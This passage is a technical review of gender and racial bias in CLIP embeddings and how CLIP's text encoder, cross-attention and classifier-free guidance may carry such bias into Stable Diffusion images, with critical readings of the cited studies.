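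Some evidence suggests that such features matter. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared CLIP's embeddings of faces with those of words for social traits, and found that facial expression changed the scores, most of all for Black women. If women smile in a larger share of FairFace photographs than men do, the women's embeddings may be more alike for that reason. Hair, makeup and expression are more plausible explanations than objects, backgrounds, colour or lighting. Objects and backgrounds affected the tests by Hirota and colleagues, but they are less likely to matter here because FairFace pictures show little besides the face. In the same tests, changing the colour typically shifted CLIP's measured gender skew by less than 5%, and changing the lighting by less than 2%.

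Wolfe and Caliskan suggest another possible explanation. In language models, names that are rare in the training text tend to have more self-similar representations, and something similar may happen in CLIP. If CLIP's training data included few pictures of older women, the model may not have learned to tell them apart well. That would be a bias, but a different one from extra attention to their gender.

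A better test would use photographs of women and men that match in pose, expression and hairstyle. The portraits in the hypodescent study would be a good start, because everyone in them faces the camera with a neutral expression against a white background. If women's embeddings were still closer together than men's, more uniform photography would no longer be a good explanation.

### Race labels on blended faces

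Hypodescent is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group, as under the American "one-drop rule". Psychologists have studied it by showing people faces that change gradually from one race to another. Wolfe and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on CLIP.

They started from the Chicago Face Database, which has photos of 597 volunteers who stated their own race. They paired Asian, Black and Latino volunteers with White volunteers of the same gender and used StyleGAN2-ADA, a network that generates realistic faces, to morph one face into the other. Each series had 21 images in steps of 5%, and they made 1,000 series for each combination of race and gender. They then checked whether "a photo of a White person" or the equivalent sentence for the other group had the higher cosine similarity with each image.

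The table shows how often CLIP chose the minority group's label, depending on how much of the blend came from the minority volunteer.

| Minority group | Gender | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | women | 98.6% | 89.1% | 52.7% |
| Asian | men | 84.4% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Black | women | 97.6% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Black | men | 96.5% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Latina or Latino | women | 92.2% | 75.8% | 50.3% |
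| Latina or Latino | men | 77.4% | 45.2% | 19.9% |

At the midpoint, CLIP chose the minority label for most of the women in all three comparisons. For men, it did so only in the Black-White comparison, and by a slim majority. Studies of human observers have found stronger hypodescent for men's faces, so Wolfe and colleagues needed to explain why CLIP differed.

In one of their suggestions, they write that, according to Radford and colleagues, CLIP "directs more attention to the physical features of women (such as hair)", a statement that later papers repeat. They think this probably comes from captions that describe women by their looks, and suggest that it may make CLIP more sensitive to signs of race in women. They also offer a different explanation, that the training data may contain too few Black, Asian or Latina women. Near the end of the paper, they call the link between attention and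 hypodescent "our hypothesis" and leave it to future work.

Some of their own figures are weak evidence against this hypothesis. If CLIP were more sensitive to racial features in women, the similarity between the images and the minority label should vary more across the women's series than across the men's, but it did not. The standard deviation was 0.025 for women and 0.028 for men in the Asian-White series, 0.019 for both in the Black-White series, and 0.013 for women and 0.014 for men in the Latino-White series. The evidence is weak because these figures mix changes within a series with differences between volunteers.

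The results for women could also arise if the minority labels scored slightly higher than "White" against women's faces regardless of their features. This could happen with "Latina" because the word specifies gender as well as ethnicity, and may therefore match a picture of a woman better than "White person" does.

### How the claim about hair spread

The attention claim in the hypodescent paper therefore describes a result from Radford and colleagues, who found that CLIP attached labels such as "brown hair" and "blonde" to congresswomen more often than to congressmen. Wolfe and colleagues ran no experiment on hair, and their comparison of women and men concerned race labels.

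The new wording, "attention to physical features", sounds like a claim about what CLIP looks at inside an image, which a count of labels cannot establish. It also covers bodies and faces in general, while the original evidence is limited to particular words used to label one set of portraits.

The markedness paper, posted a day after the hypodescent paper, describes the same result more accurately. In it, Wolfe and Caliskan credit Radford et al. and Agarwal et al. with finding that CLIP disproportionately associates descriptions of appearance with images of women.

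Wu and colleagues, who developed a method for reducing gender bias in Stable Diffusion, repeat the attention sentence almost word for word. They cite the hypodescent paper as having "observed" the effect and leave out that paper's credit to Radford and colleagues. The hypodescent paper does contain the sentence, but it does not measure the effect. The proper source for the hair labels is the original CLIP paper, and the attention wording seems to begin with Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan.

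Other authors stayed closer to the original result. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023) write in *Multimodal Composite Association Score*, a study of bias in image generators, that CLIP assigns words about physical appearance, such as "blonde", more often to women. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* also refers to appearance-related descriptions.

Wu and colleagues also cite the hypodescent paper for their statement that CLIP's biases can propagate into generated images. The paper again offers less support than the citation suggests, because Wolfe and colleagues tested no text-to-image generator and used StyleGAN2-ADA only to make the test faces. They write of the "potential" for biases to spread, because developers had used CLIP in building the image generators DALL-E and DALL-E 2. They mention that DALL-E 2's documentation reports that it generates too many people who look White. This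 fits their finding that, across the blended faces, similarity to "person" correlated much more strongly with similarity to "White" (0.60 to 0.82) than with similarity to the minority labels (0.11 to 0.40). The markedness paper leaves the effect on generated images to future research.

### Experiments that do involve hair

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined physical features more directly. It studied a classifier that predicts gender from CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding into components, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. A component for "blondes" was associated with the prediction "female", one for "bearded" with "male", and one for glasses moderately with "male". Changing these components in example photographs supported these associations.

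This is better evidence than a label count for a link between hair colour and gender in CLIP's embeddings. But it doesn't support the idea that physical features matter mainly for women, since a beard is also a physical feature. The result also comes from a classifier for photographs, so it doesn't show whether the text vector for "woman" contains anything about blonde hair.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found an asymmetry in a different task, in which vision-language models separated gay from straight faces. It estimated how much each part of the face contributed to that separation. Skin and hair had the largest weights, and hair contributed substantially more for faces that looked female than for those that looked male. The study connects this with the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. It used CLIP itself to sort the faces by apparent gender, a method it describes as coarse and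 noisy. Hair can therefore matter more in pictures of women, at least when models classify sexual orientation, but this is not a general measure of how CLIP represents women.

The closest work on bodies is a separate study in which Wolfe, Caliskan and others examine sexual objectification, using saliency maps to show which parts of a picture affect CLIP's scores.

### Attention in the technical sense

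In a transformer, the type of network in CLIP's ViT models, attention is a specific calculation. The image encoder cuts a picture into patches and processes them in a series of layers, each with several attention heads. A head gives every patch a weight and adds up information from the patches in proportion to those weights. Its contribution to the final embedding is

$$h=\sum_i P(\alpha_i W z_i)$$

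where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight of patch $i$, $z_i$ is the patch's current vector, $W$ is a transformation that the head has learned, and $P$ maps the result into the space that CLIP's images and texts share. Nobody can recover the weights $\alpha_i$ from self-similarity or from a ranking of labels, because both use only the finished embeddings. These weights are also separate from cross-attention in Stable Diffusion, by which the noise prediction network reads the prompt.

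Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, asked whether image encoders built on attention are more biased than convolutional ones, an older design that builds up a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels. They had CLIP label pictures of men and women from a list of 100 occupations, using four image encoders. The three most common labels covered, on average, about 59% of the pictures of women with the attention-based encoders and 52.5% with the convolutional ones. For men, the difference was only about one percentage point.

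Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that attention lets a transformer take in more of the picture and so pick up more cues to gender. But they compared two complete transformer encoders with two complete convolutional ones, and did not measure attention weights. The results for the two kinds also overlapped, since the figure for women was 54% with one transformer and 56% with one convolutional encoder.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked at individual heads. They used a LAION-trained ViT-L/14, which has 384 heads, and 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions. For each head and profession, they averaged the head's contributions across the photographs and compared this average with the text embeddings of the profession and of words such as "woman" and "man". This gave them a list of heads that might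 carry gender information into the choice of profession.

They then replaced the output of each suspect head with its average over all images, so the head no longer responded to the individual image. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when gender and the predicted profession are unrelated and 1 when the relationship is as strong as possible. Neutralising four suspect heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Neutralising four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average.

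One head in the final layer had most of the effect. Before the change, CLIP labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors. With that head alone neutralised, it labelled 60.9% as nurses and 26.3% as doctors. Accuracy for actual nurses fell by 5.4 points when all four heads were neutralised, which suggests that CLIP had been getting some nurses right because they looked like women. The same method worked poorly for age, where neutralising three suspect heads lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222.

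This experiment changes a part of CLIP and observes the result, so it is stronger evidence about mechanism than a correlation would be. But the overall reduction is only 5%, and Yasser and colleagues chose the cut-offs for selecting heads by searching 2,400 combinations for the lowest V on the same photographs. They cite the random heads as a safeguard, but those heads did not go through a comparable search, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of the selected heads.

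The experiment also concerns professions. Because it switches off a head's whole response to a picture, it does not show whether the head was responding to a woman's hair, face or clothes.

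## How a prompt's associations pass from the text encoder into the image

Yasser and colleagues switched off attention heads in CLIP's image encoder, but only the text encoder can pass CLIP's associations directly into Stable Diffusion's pictures. It could pass on gender associations even when the prompt doesn't mention gender, as in "a photo of a nurse."

### From words to vectors

The text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "A photo of a nurse" has five tokens. The encoder adds a start marker and an end marker, pads the sequence to 77 places and gives each place a vector. It then updates these vectors, called hidden states, in a series of layers. In each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it.

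Stable Diffusion 1 uses the "non-pooled output" of the encoder, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The noise prediction network therefore receives all 77 vectors, each with 768 numbers, rather than one summary of the prompt.

CLIP's text encoder computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so the vectors for "a photo of a" are the same whether the next word is "nurse" or "plumber". All the information the encoder provides about the job, including any association with gender, is in the vectors for the job word and the tokens after it.

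CLIP can learn to associate "nurse" with women if most captions containing the word come with pictures of women. Training compares pictures only with the vector at each caption's end marker, but the encoder builds that vector from the ones before it, so training changes those earlier vectors too.

Wu and colleagues looked for gender in these hidden states. They ran 257,478 short biographies of people in 28 professions through Stable Diffusion's text encoder and used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states into components. For each profession, they subtracted the average for women from the average for men to get a gender direction. Because the biographies included names and pronouns, these directions show how the encoder represents a nurse whose gender is stated. They don't show whether it associates the word "nurse" by itself with women.

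### How cross-attention works

Stable Diffusion 1 turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a compressed grid of 64 by 64 locations. At several points in the noise prediction network, every location in the network's current version of this grid takes in information from the prompt. Rombach and colleagues define this operation, cross-attention, as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

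$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's description of the noisy picture at step $t$, $\tau(y)$ contains the prompt's vectors, and $d$ is the length of each query and key. Each location has a query (a row of $Q$), and each token has a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The softmax turns the matches between a location's query and the tokens' keys into weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much of each token's value the location receives.

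For example, if the match at a location where a face is forming is 2 for "nurse" and 0 for "photo", the weights are 88% and 12%, ignoring other tokens. The location therefore receives mostly the value of "nurse". If that value resembles the value of "woman", it will push the face towards a woman's.

The noise prediction network learned the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ from its own training pictures, so in principle $W_V$ could discard whatever the encoder adds about gender. But the network has to respond to gender when a prompt mentions it, and Wu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the wrong gender in only 0.84% of pictures whose prompts specified one.

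Multiplying by a matrix is also a linear operation. If the vector for "nurse" is the sum of a neutral part $n$ and a part $g$ that points from "man" to "woman", then

$$W_V(n+g)=W_Vn+W_Vg$$

The gender part of a word's encoding adds the same amount to the value as it would for any other word. This is a good reason to expect some of the encoder's bias to get through. We can't infer from this how much the bias affects the final picture, because the rest of the network is not linear and may have learned to treat "nurse" differently from "woman".

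The network repeats all this at every step, often 50 times for one picture, using the same prompt vectors each time. Each step starts from the picture the previous step produced, so if the early steps produce something that looks slightly like a woman, later steps tend to sharpen that resemblance. A small influence at the beginning can therefore decide the gender of the final figure.

### Classifier-free guidance

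At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced this method to get clearer pictures, though with less variety. It is called "classifier-free" because an earlier method used a separate image classifier to steer the picture towards its label.

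Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the formula as

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+w\,[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

where $\epsilon(c)$ is the prediction with prompt $c$, $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ the prediction with the empty prompt, and $w$ the guidance scale. With $w=1$ there is no exaggeration. CompVis' example code for Stable Diffusion 1 uses 7.5. (Ho and Salimans count differently, so that 7.5 here is 6.5 in their paper.) To teach the network to work without a prompt, CompVis dropped the caption from 10% of the training examples in later versions of Stable Diffusion 1.

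Take one of the numbers in the noise prediction, and suppose that it is 0.50 for the empty prompt, 0.52 for "a photo of a person" and 0.54 for "a photo of a nurse". With a scale of 7.5, the guided predictions for the two prompts are

$$0.50+7.5\times0.02=0.65\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.50+7.5\times0.04=0.80$$

The difference between "person" and "nurse" has grown from 0.02 to 0.15.

We can estimate what this does to the share of women. In the ideal case, guidance samples pictures $x$ from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$. If the prompt fits all pictures of women equally well, and all pictures of men equally well, the odds of getting a woman are

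$$\text{odds}_w=\text{odds}_\varnothing\left(\frac{\text{odds}_c}{\text{odds}_\varnothing}\right)^w$$

where $\text{odds}_\varnothing$ are the odds with the empty prompt and $\text{odds}_c$ the odds with the prompt but no exaggeration. The table applies this formula to some invented shares of women.

| Empty prompt | Prompt, scale 1 | Prompt, scale 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% |
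| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 7% |

In the last row, the prompt alone gives an even split between women and men, but guidance removes nearly all the women. This happens because guidance exaggerates how the prompt's results differ from the empty prompt's, and the empty prompt gives more women than men.

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a much milder form of this pattern in real generators. They compared the share of women at low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations. In Stable Diffusion 3, raising the guidance scale tended to lower the share of women unless it started at about 61% or more. For FLUX.2, the threshold was 63%. They attribute this to a female bias in what the generators produce for an empty prompt.

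They tested the explanation by moving the empty prompt's embedding along the direction from the text encoder's vector for "female" to its vector for "male". The turning points fell to 52% and 50%. This is fairly direct evidence that a gender direction in the text embeddings affects the gender of the people in the pictures. It shows that the encoder can influence the result through the empty prompt as well as the word "nurse".

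The measured effects are far smaller than those in the table. In male-dominated occupations where guidance increased the share of men, the average increase was 8.4 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 3 and 18.2 in FLUX.2. One reason is that the formula describes an ideal case. Ho and Salimans note that the guided prediction doesn't generally correspond to any real classifier. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) also found that guidance pulls pictures towards a typical example only up to a point. In its tests of features such as the colour of a flower, some variety remained even at high scales.

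Kim and colleagues separate the bias at guidance scale $w$ into two parts. Model bias is the difference between the target, such as 50% women, and the share at a reference scale, which is 1 for an ordinary model. Guidance bias is the further change between that scale and $w$. The text encoder can affect both parts, so neither isolates its contribution. Guidance also enlarges a difference that the noise prediction network learned from its own training images. It had the same kind of effect in the version of FLUX.2 that Kim and colleagues tested, which has no CLIP encoder.

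### Does "nurse" lean female?

Kuchlous and colleagues measured the gender association of 12 job words using CLIP's text encoder alone. They took the cosine similarity between each word and the same word with "male" or "female" in front.

| Occupation | With "male" | With "female" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.052 |
| chemist | 0.962 | 0.923 | 0.039 |
| chef | 0.954 | 0.918 | 0.036 |
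| architect | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.033 |
| biologist | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.029 |
| professor | 0.968 | 0.950 | 0.018 |
| doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| teacher | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.011 |
| hairdresser | 0.951 | 0.958 | −0.007 |
| receptionist | 0.954 | 0.962 | −0.008 |
| nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 |

The order seems to largely follow the usual stereotypes, with "firefighter" at one end and "nurse" at the other. The angle between "nurse" and "female nurse" is about 13 degrees, compared with about 18 degrees between "nurse" and "male nurse".

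The zero point is harder to trust, because "teacher" and "librarian" both come out closer to "male" although most teachers and librarians in the United States are women. "Teacher" has the same two scores as "doctor". CLIP may treat men as the default for most jobs, which would fit Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that it labels men by gender less often than it does women. But "female" may also move a vector further than "male" does, whatever noun follows, and the measure would then show a male lean for words that have none.

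One way to reduce this problem is to compare each job with the average. The mean difference across the 12 jobs is 0.018 towards "male". Relative to that, "professor" is neutral, "doctor" and "teacher" lean very slightly female, and "nurse" leans female by 0.040. But the average depends on which jobs are in the list, so it isn't a true zero either. A better control would apply the same test to many nouns that have little to do with gender.

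The table is therefore decent evidence that CLIP's text encoder places "nurse" further towards "female" than "firefighter", but weak evidence about which way a word near the middle leans.

### A theorem about biased embeddings

Kuchlous and colleagues also offer a proof that biased embeddings lead to biased pictures. Let $p_b$ be the distribution of pictures that a generator produces for the prompt "nurse", and let $p_f$ and $p_m$ be the distributions for "female nurse" and "male nurse". The proof compares these distributions using total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of pictures. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

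The proof makes two assumptions. One limits how quickly the generator's output can change with the prompt. If $s_t(x,y)$ is the network's output (up to scaling) for a noisy picture $x$ and a prompt vector $y$, then for some constant $L$

$$\|s_t(x,y)-s_t(x,y')\|\le L\,\|y-y'\|$$

The other is that the two gendered prompts produce clearly different pictures, so that $\text{TV}(p_f,p_m)\ge1-\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.

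Now suppose that "nurse" and "female nurse" have similar vectors. By the first assumption, the network's outputs for the two prompts are similar at every moment. Adding up the differences over a denoising process of length $T$ and applying a standard inequality gives

$$\text{TV}(p_b,p_f)\le\sqrt T\,L\,\|e(\text{nurse})-e(\text{female nurse})\|$$

where $e$ is the text encoder. If the distance between the two vectors is at most $\varepsilon/(\sqrt T L)$, then $\text{TV}(p_b,p_f)\le\varepsilon$. Since pictures of male and female nurses hardly overlap, it follows that $\text{TV}(p_b,p_m)\ge1-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the pictures for "nurse" would be nearly the same as those for "female nurse" and would overlap by at most 20% with those for "male nurse".

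The argument is valid, but the vectors have to be very close for it to apply. Kuchlous and colleagues themselves call this "an extremely strong requirement". Their own table suggests that CLIP's vector for "nurse" doesn't meet it. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so "nurse" is 0.23 from "female nurse" and 0.31 from "male nurse". The two gendered prompts can then be at most 0.55 apart. To produce clearly different pictures from vectors that close together, the network must be quite sensitive. The same inequality gives

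$$\sqrt T\,L\ge\frac{1-\varepsilon}{0.55}$$

The theorem therefore applies only if the distance from "nurse" to "female nurse" is at most $0.55\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ that limit is 0.06. The paper requires $\varepsilon$ to be less than half the smallest share of pictures that any group should get, so with two groups $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.25, which keeps the limit below about 0.18. The actual distance is 0.23, so the theorem does not apply to "nurse", and jobs with a weaker gender lean are even further from meeting its condition.

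The proof supports only the claim that an extremely biased text embedding rules out balanced pictures. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that balanced pictures require an unbiased embedding.

The noise prediction network also learns from pictures of nurses. If it learned perfectly, it would reproduce the mix of men and women paired with the word "nurse" in its training data. The encoder would only have to give each prompt a different vector, and it wouldn't matter which other vectors were nearby. Real networks learn imperfectly and tend to treat similar vectors similarly, especially for words they have seldom seen. So the encoder's bias probably matters most where the training data has few examples, and less for a common word such as "nurse".

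### A generator trained on balanced pictures

Kuchlous and colleagues tested this in an experiment alongside the proof. They trained a small diffusion model on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each category. For the prompts, they used word2vec, an older set of word embeddings in which "nurse" is more similar to "woman" (0.441) than to "man" (0.255), while "philosopher" is more similar to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176).

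The training data paired each picture of a female nurse with the words "woman", "nurse" and "person". The model learned "woman" entirely from pictures of women, and "nurse" from an even mix of women and men. If some of what it learned about "woman" carried over to "nurse", the likely reason would be that the two words have similar vectors.

In the new pictures, 59.6% of nurses were women, compared with 44.6% of philosophers and 50.4% of people in general. These differences are in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. Two reviewers sorted the pictures by hand and kept only 109 of the 170 pictures of nurses. If men and women were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time for nurses and 25% of the time for philosophers. The evidence for a difference between the two jobs is stronger, since a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time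 if both had the same share of women. The reviewers also rejected pictures that didn't match the occupation, so they evidently knew the prompts, which could have influenced their judgements about gender.

This experiment shows that embeddings can plausibly cause some bias on their own. It also suggests that balanced training data limit the effect, since a strong gender skew in the embeddings moved the share of women among nurses by only about ten percentage points. Neither figure transfers to Stable Diffusion, because the experiment's model did not use CLIP, made images of 64 by 64 pixels, and had a vocabulary of five words.

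### The vectors that Stable Diffusion uses

Most measurements of bias in CLIP use the vector that CLIP compares with pictures. CLIP makes this vector by projecting the one at the text's end marker into a space shared by texts and pictures. The noise prediction network in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 instead receives the hidden states for all the tokens, without this projection. CLIP's training acts directly on the projected vector but only indirectly on the hidden state for a word such as "nurse", so a bias measured in the projected vector could be larger or smaller in the hidden states.

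The difference is greater in Stable Diffusion 2, which, according to Stability AI, takes its vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Podell and colleagues' SDXL does the same with two encoders and joins their vectors. It also receives one summary vector for the whole prompt, which is closer to what the usual tests of CLIP measure.

| Generator | CLIP text encoder | What the noise prediction network receives | Numbers per token |
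|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | the encoder's output for every token | 768 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | second-to-last layer, every token | 1,024 |
| SDXL | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | second-to-last layers of both, every token, plus a summary vector from ViT-bigG | 2,048 |

The table also shows why it matters which CLIP model a study tested. Mandal and colleagues examined Stable Diffusion 2 with several of OpenAI's CLIP models and treated the bias in the text embeddings as the bias of the generator's encoder, which is actually an OpenCLIP model. Kuchlous and colleagues don't name the version behind their table of job words. Al Sahili and colleagues found that crime-label scores varied widely between CLIP models, so a result for one version is only a rough guide to another.

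An ideal test for Stable Diffusion 1 would take the hidden states of the model's text encoder for "a photo of a nurse", apply the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, and check how far the resulting keys and values lean towards those of "a photo of a woman". This would measure the bias where it enters the noise prediction network. The test would use no photographs, and so no image encoder.

### Other ways CLIP can shape the pictures

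CLIP's image encoder can still influence a generator indirectly, and in some systems it has a direct role. DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, uses CLIP's image embeddings as an intermediate step. Mandal and colleagues describe how CLIP first turns the prompt into a text embedding. A second model, the prior, uses the text embedding to produce an image embedding, and a diffusion model turns the image embedding into a picture. Biases in how CLIP embeds photographs of men and women, such as those that Wolfe and Caliskan measured, are therefore more relevant to DALL-E 2 than to Stable Diffusion.

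CLIP also helps to select training pictures. LAION used it to discard pairs in which the caption and picture matched poorly. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 then used a CLIP-based detector to remove explicit pictures, and kept only pictures with a high enough aesthetic score.

Such filters could introduce bias even if the text encoder were neutral. Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses and compared all of them with the words "nurse" and "doctor". For "nurse", the women's pictures averaged 0.833 and the men's 0.772. For "doctor", the men's pictures scored slightly higher, at 0.800 against 0.780. A filter that drops low-scoring pairs would probably remove more pictures of male nurses than of female ones, so the generator would learn from a more skewed collection. A generator with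 a different text encoder would have the same problem if it were trained on the same filtered pictures.

The same scores can affect developers' choice of generator. CLIPScore, a common test of whether pictures match their prompts, is based on CLIP's cosine similarity. Kuchlous and colleagues point out that a generator that draws only male doctors and female nurses would score higher than a balanced one. They suggest comparing each picture of a doctor with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score. This made the result roughly independent of the gender ratio.

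Some systems use CLIP to guide image generation. At each step, CLIP scores how well the unfinished image matches the prompt, and the system changes the image to raise the score. Classifier-free guidance is a separate method that needs no image encoder.

In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a CLIP-guided version of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the prompt "a respected doctor at the hospital", 16.0% of the pictures showed women. The researchers then had a language model replace one word at a time with alternatives that fit the sentence. Replacing "doctor" raised the share of women to 53.3%, replacing "respected" raised it to 26.7%, and replacing "hospital" lowered it to zero.

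This is good evidence that a supposedly neutral job title can strongly affect the gender of the people in the pictures. The size of the effect depends on the replacement words, which included "nurse", a word with its own gender association. The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from the text encoder, because CLIP encoded the prompt, guided the picture and classified the gender of the result, and the noise prediction network had its own associations with "doctor".

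## Studies that compare the encoder's bias with the bias of the output

Several studies have measured bias both in CLIP and in the output of a system that contains it. Unlike the LightFair study, they did not change the encoder, so most of them can show whether the two biases agree but not whether one causes the other. Some examined image generators, while others used CLIP to search for pictures, write captions or answer questions.

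### The training pictures, CLIP and the generated pictures

In the Fair Diffusion paper, *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) looked for gender bias in the training pictures from LAION-5B, in CLIP, and in the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates. In the appendix, they name CLIP as a source of the shift in bias between the training data and the output.

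To examine the data, the researchers used CLIP to search the English part of LAION-5B for pictures matching "A photo of the face of a firefighter" and similar phrases for about 150 occupations. They kept the 1.83 million pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.27. They then generated 250 pictures per occupation from the same phrases. A separate classifier, FairFace, labelled the people in both collections as women or men.

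In 56% of the occupations, the generated pictures were further from an even split between women and men than the LAION pictures. In 22% they were closer to it, and in the remaining 22% the share of women differed by at most four percentage points between the two sets. Teachers were almost evenly split in LAION but not in the generated pictures, designers were less skewed in the generated pictures, and the majority gender among aides switched. With only 250 pictures per occupation, some of these differences are noise. If the true share of women were 50%, the share in a sample this size would be off by more than four points about a fifth of the time. But noise is unlikely to explain why bias was amplified so much more often than it was reduced.

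For CLIP, the team used a test that compares pictures with pictures. Let $A$ be a set of pictures about science and $B$ a set about the arts. The association of a person's photograph $w$ with science rather than the arts is

$$s(w)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the average of $s$ for men minus the average for women, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over everyone. It was 0.63 for science against the arts, 0.57 for engineering against caregiving and 0.58 for career against family. An effect of 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

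When Friedrich and colleagues compared White men with Black women instead, the first two scores rose to 1.48 and 1.57. They conclude that race amplifies the gender bias, but the comparison changes gender and race together, so much of the increase could come from race alone.

These results show bias in the expected direction in the data, CLIP and the output, but they don't establish that CLIP's bias caused the shift from data to output. If it did, the occupations with the strongest lean in CLIP should shift most. The results can't test this directly because the CLIP scores are for broad fields and the picture counts are for single occupations. The CLIP scores also come from the image encoder, not the text encoder. Classifier-free guidance can change the share of women too, even in a generator without CLIP. The paper's main text makes a more cautious claim than its appendix, stating that it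 is difficult to attribute the shift to one component.

An image generator can produce gender-balanced pictures even with a biased text encoder, if something else in the system counteracts the bias. Fair Diffusion's correction method leaves the text encoder unchanged. At each generation step, it steers the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, choosing the direction at random for each picture. This brought the median share of women to within four percentage points of 50%, both for occupations that were mostly female in LAION and for those that were mostly male.

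### Following a gender word through Stable Diffusion

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, came closer to examining the text encoder itself. They made about 73,000 sets of three prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a person at a table", "a woman at a table" and "a man at a table". Most sets came from collections of image captions. For another 811, the team used sentences about professions written by ChatGPT, adding "female" or "male" before the job title. Stable Diffusion started from the same random noise for every prompt in a set, so any difference between the images came from the wording.

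They then tested whether the neutral version was more similar to the feminine or the masculine one in the text embeddings, in the compressed pictures after the last noise-removal step, and in the finished pictures. They used several measures for the finished pictures, from a pixel-based comparison to the embeddings of image networks such as DINO, which was trained on pictures without captions.

The table gives some of the cosine similarities. In each cell, the first number compares neutral with feminine and the second compares neutral with masculine. The captions here are from GCC, a collection of captioned web pictures.

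| Version and prompts | Text embedding | Compressed picture | Finished picture (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, captions | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.543 / 0.576 |
| 2.0, captions | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.767 / 0.790 | 0.545 / 0.581 |
| 2.1, captions | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.755 / 0.782 | 0.527 / 0.566 |
| 1.4, professions | 0.854 / 0.862 | 0.765 / 0.783 | 0.528 / 0.555 |
| 2.0, professions | 0.858 / 0.858 | 0.766 / 0.779 | 0.537 / 0.556 |
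| 2.1, professions | 0.858 / 0.858 | 0.759 / 0.778 | 0.521 / 0.548 |

The neutral version of a caption is closer to the masculine version than to the feminine one at every stage. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia conclude that gender bias "originates from the text embedding" and continues through the rest of the process. They repeat this in an extended version, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), and recommend that developers start by debiasing the text embeddings. The extended version uses the same three generators and the same sources of prompts, so it isn't an independent replication.

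The conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The text embedding is computed before the image, so bias in the embedding will always precede bias in the image, whether or not one causes the other. A better test is whether the two biases rise and fall together, and in this table they don't.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 have different text encoders. For captions, the gap between the two similarities is 0.022 in version 1.4's encoder and 0.002 in version 2.0's. Part of this difference is a matter of scale, because the newer encoder gives all three prompts very similar vectors. But the gap is smaller even relative to that scale. If we measure distance as one minus the similarity, "woman" is about a third further than "man" from the neutral prompt in the older encoder, and only about a tenth further in the newer one. The gap in the finished pictures went from 0.033 to 0.036. If the encoder's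 bias determined the size of the bias in the pictures, we would expect that gap to have shrunk too, although this isn't a clean experiment because the two generators also differ in their training data.

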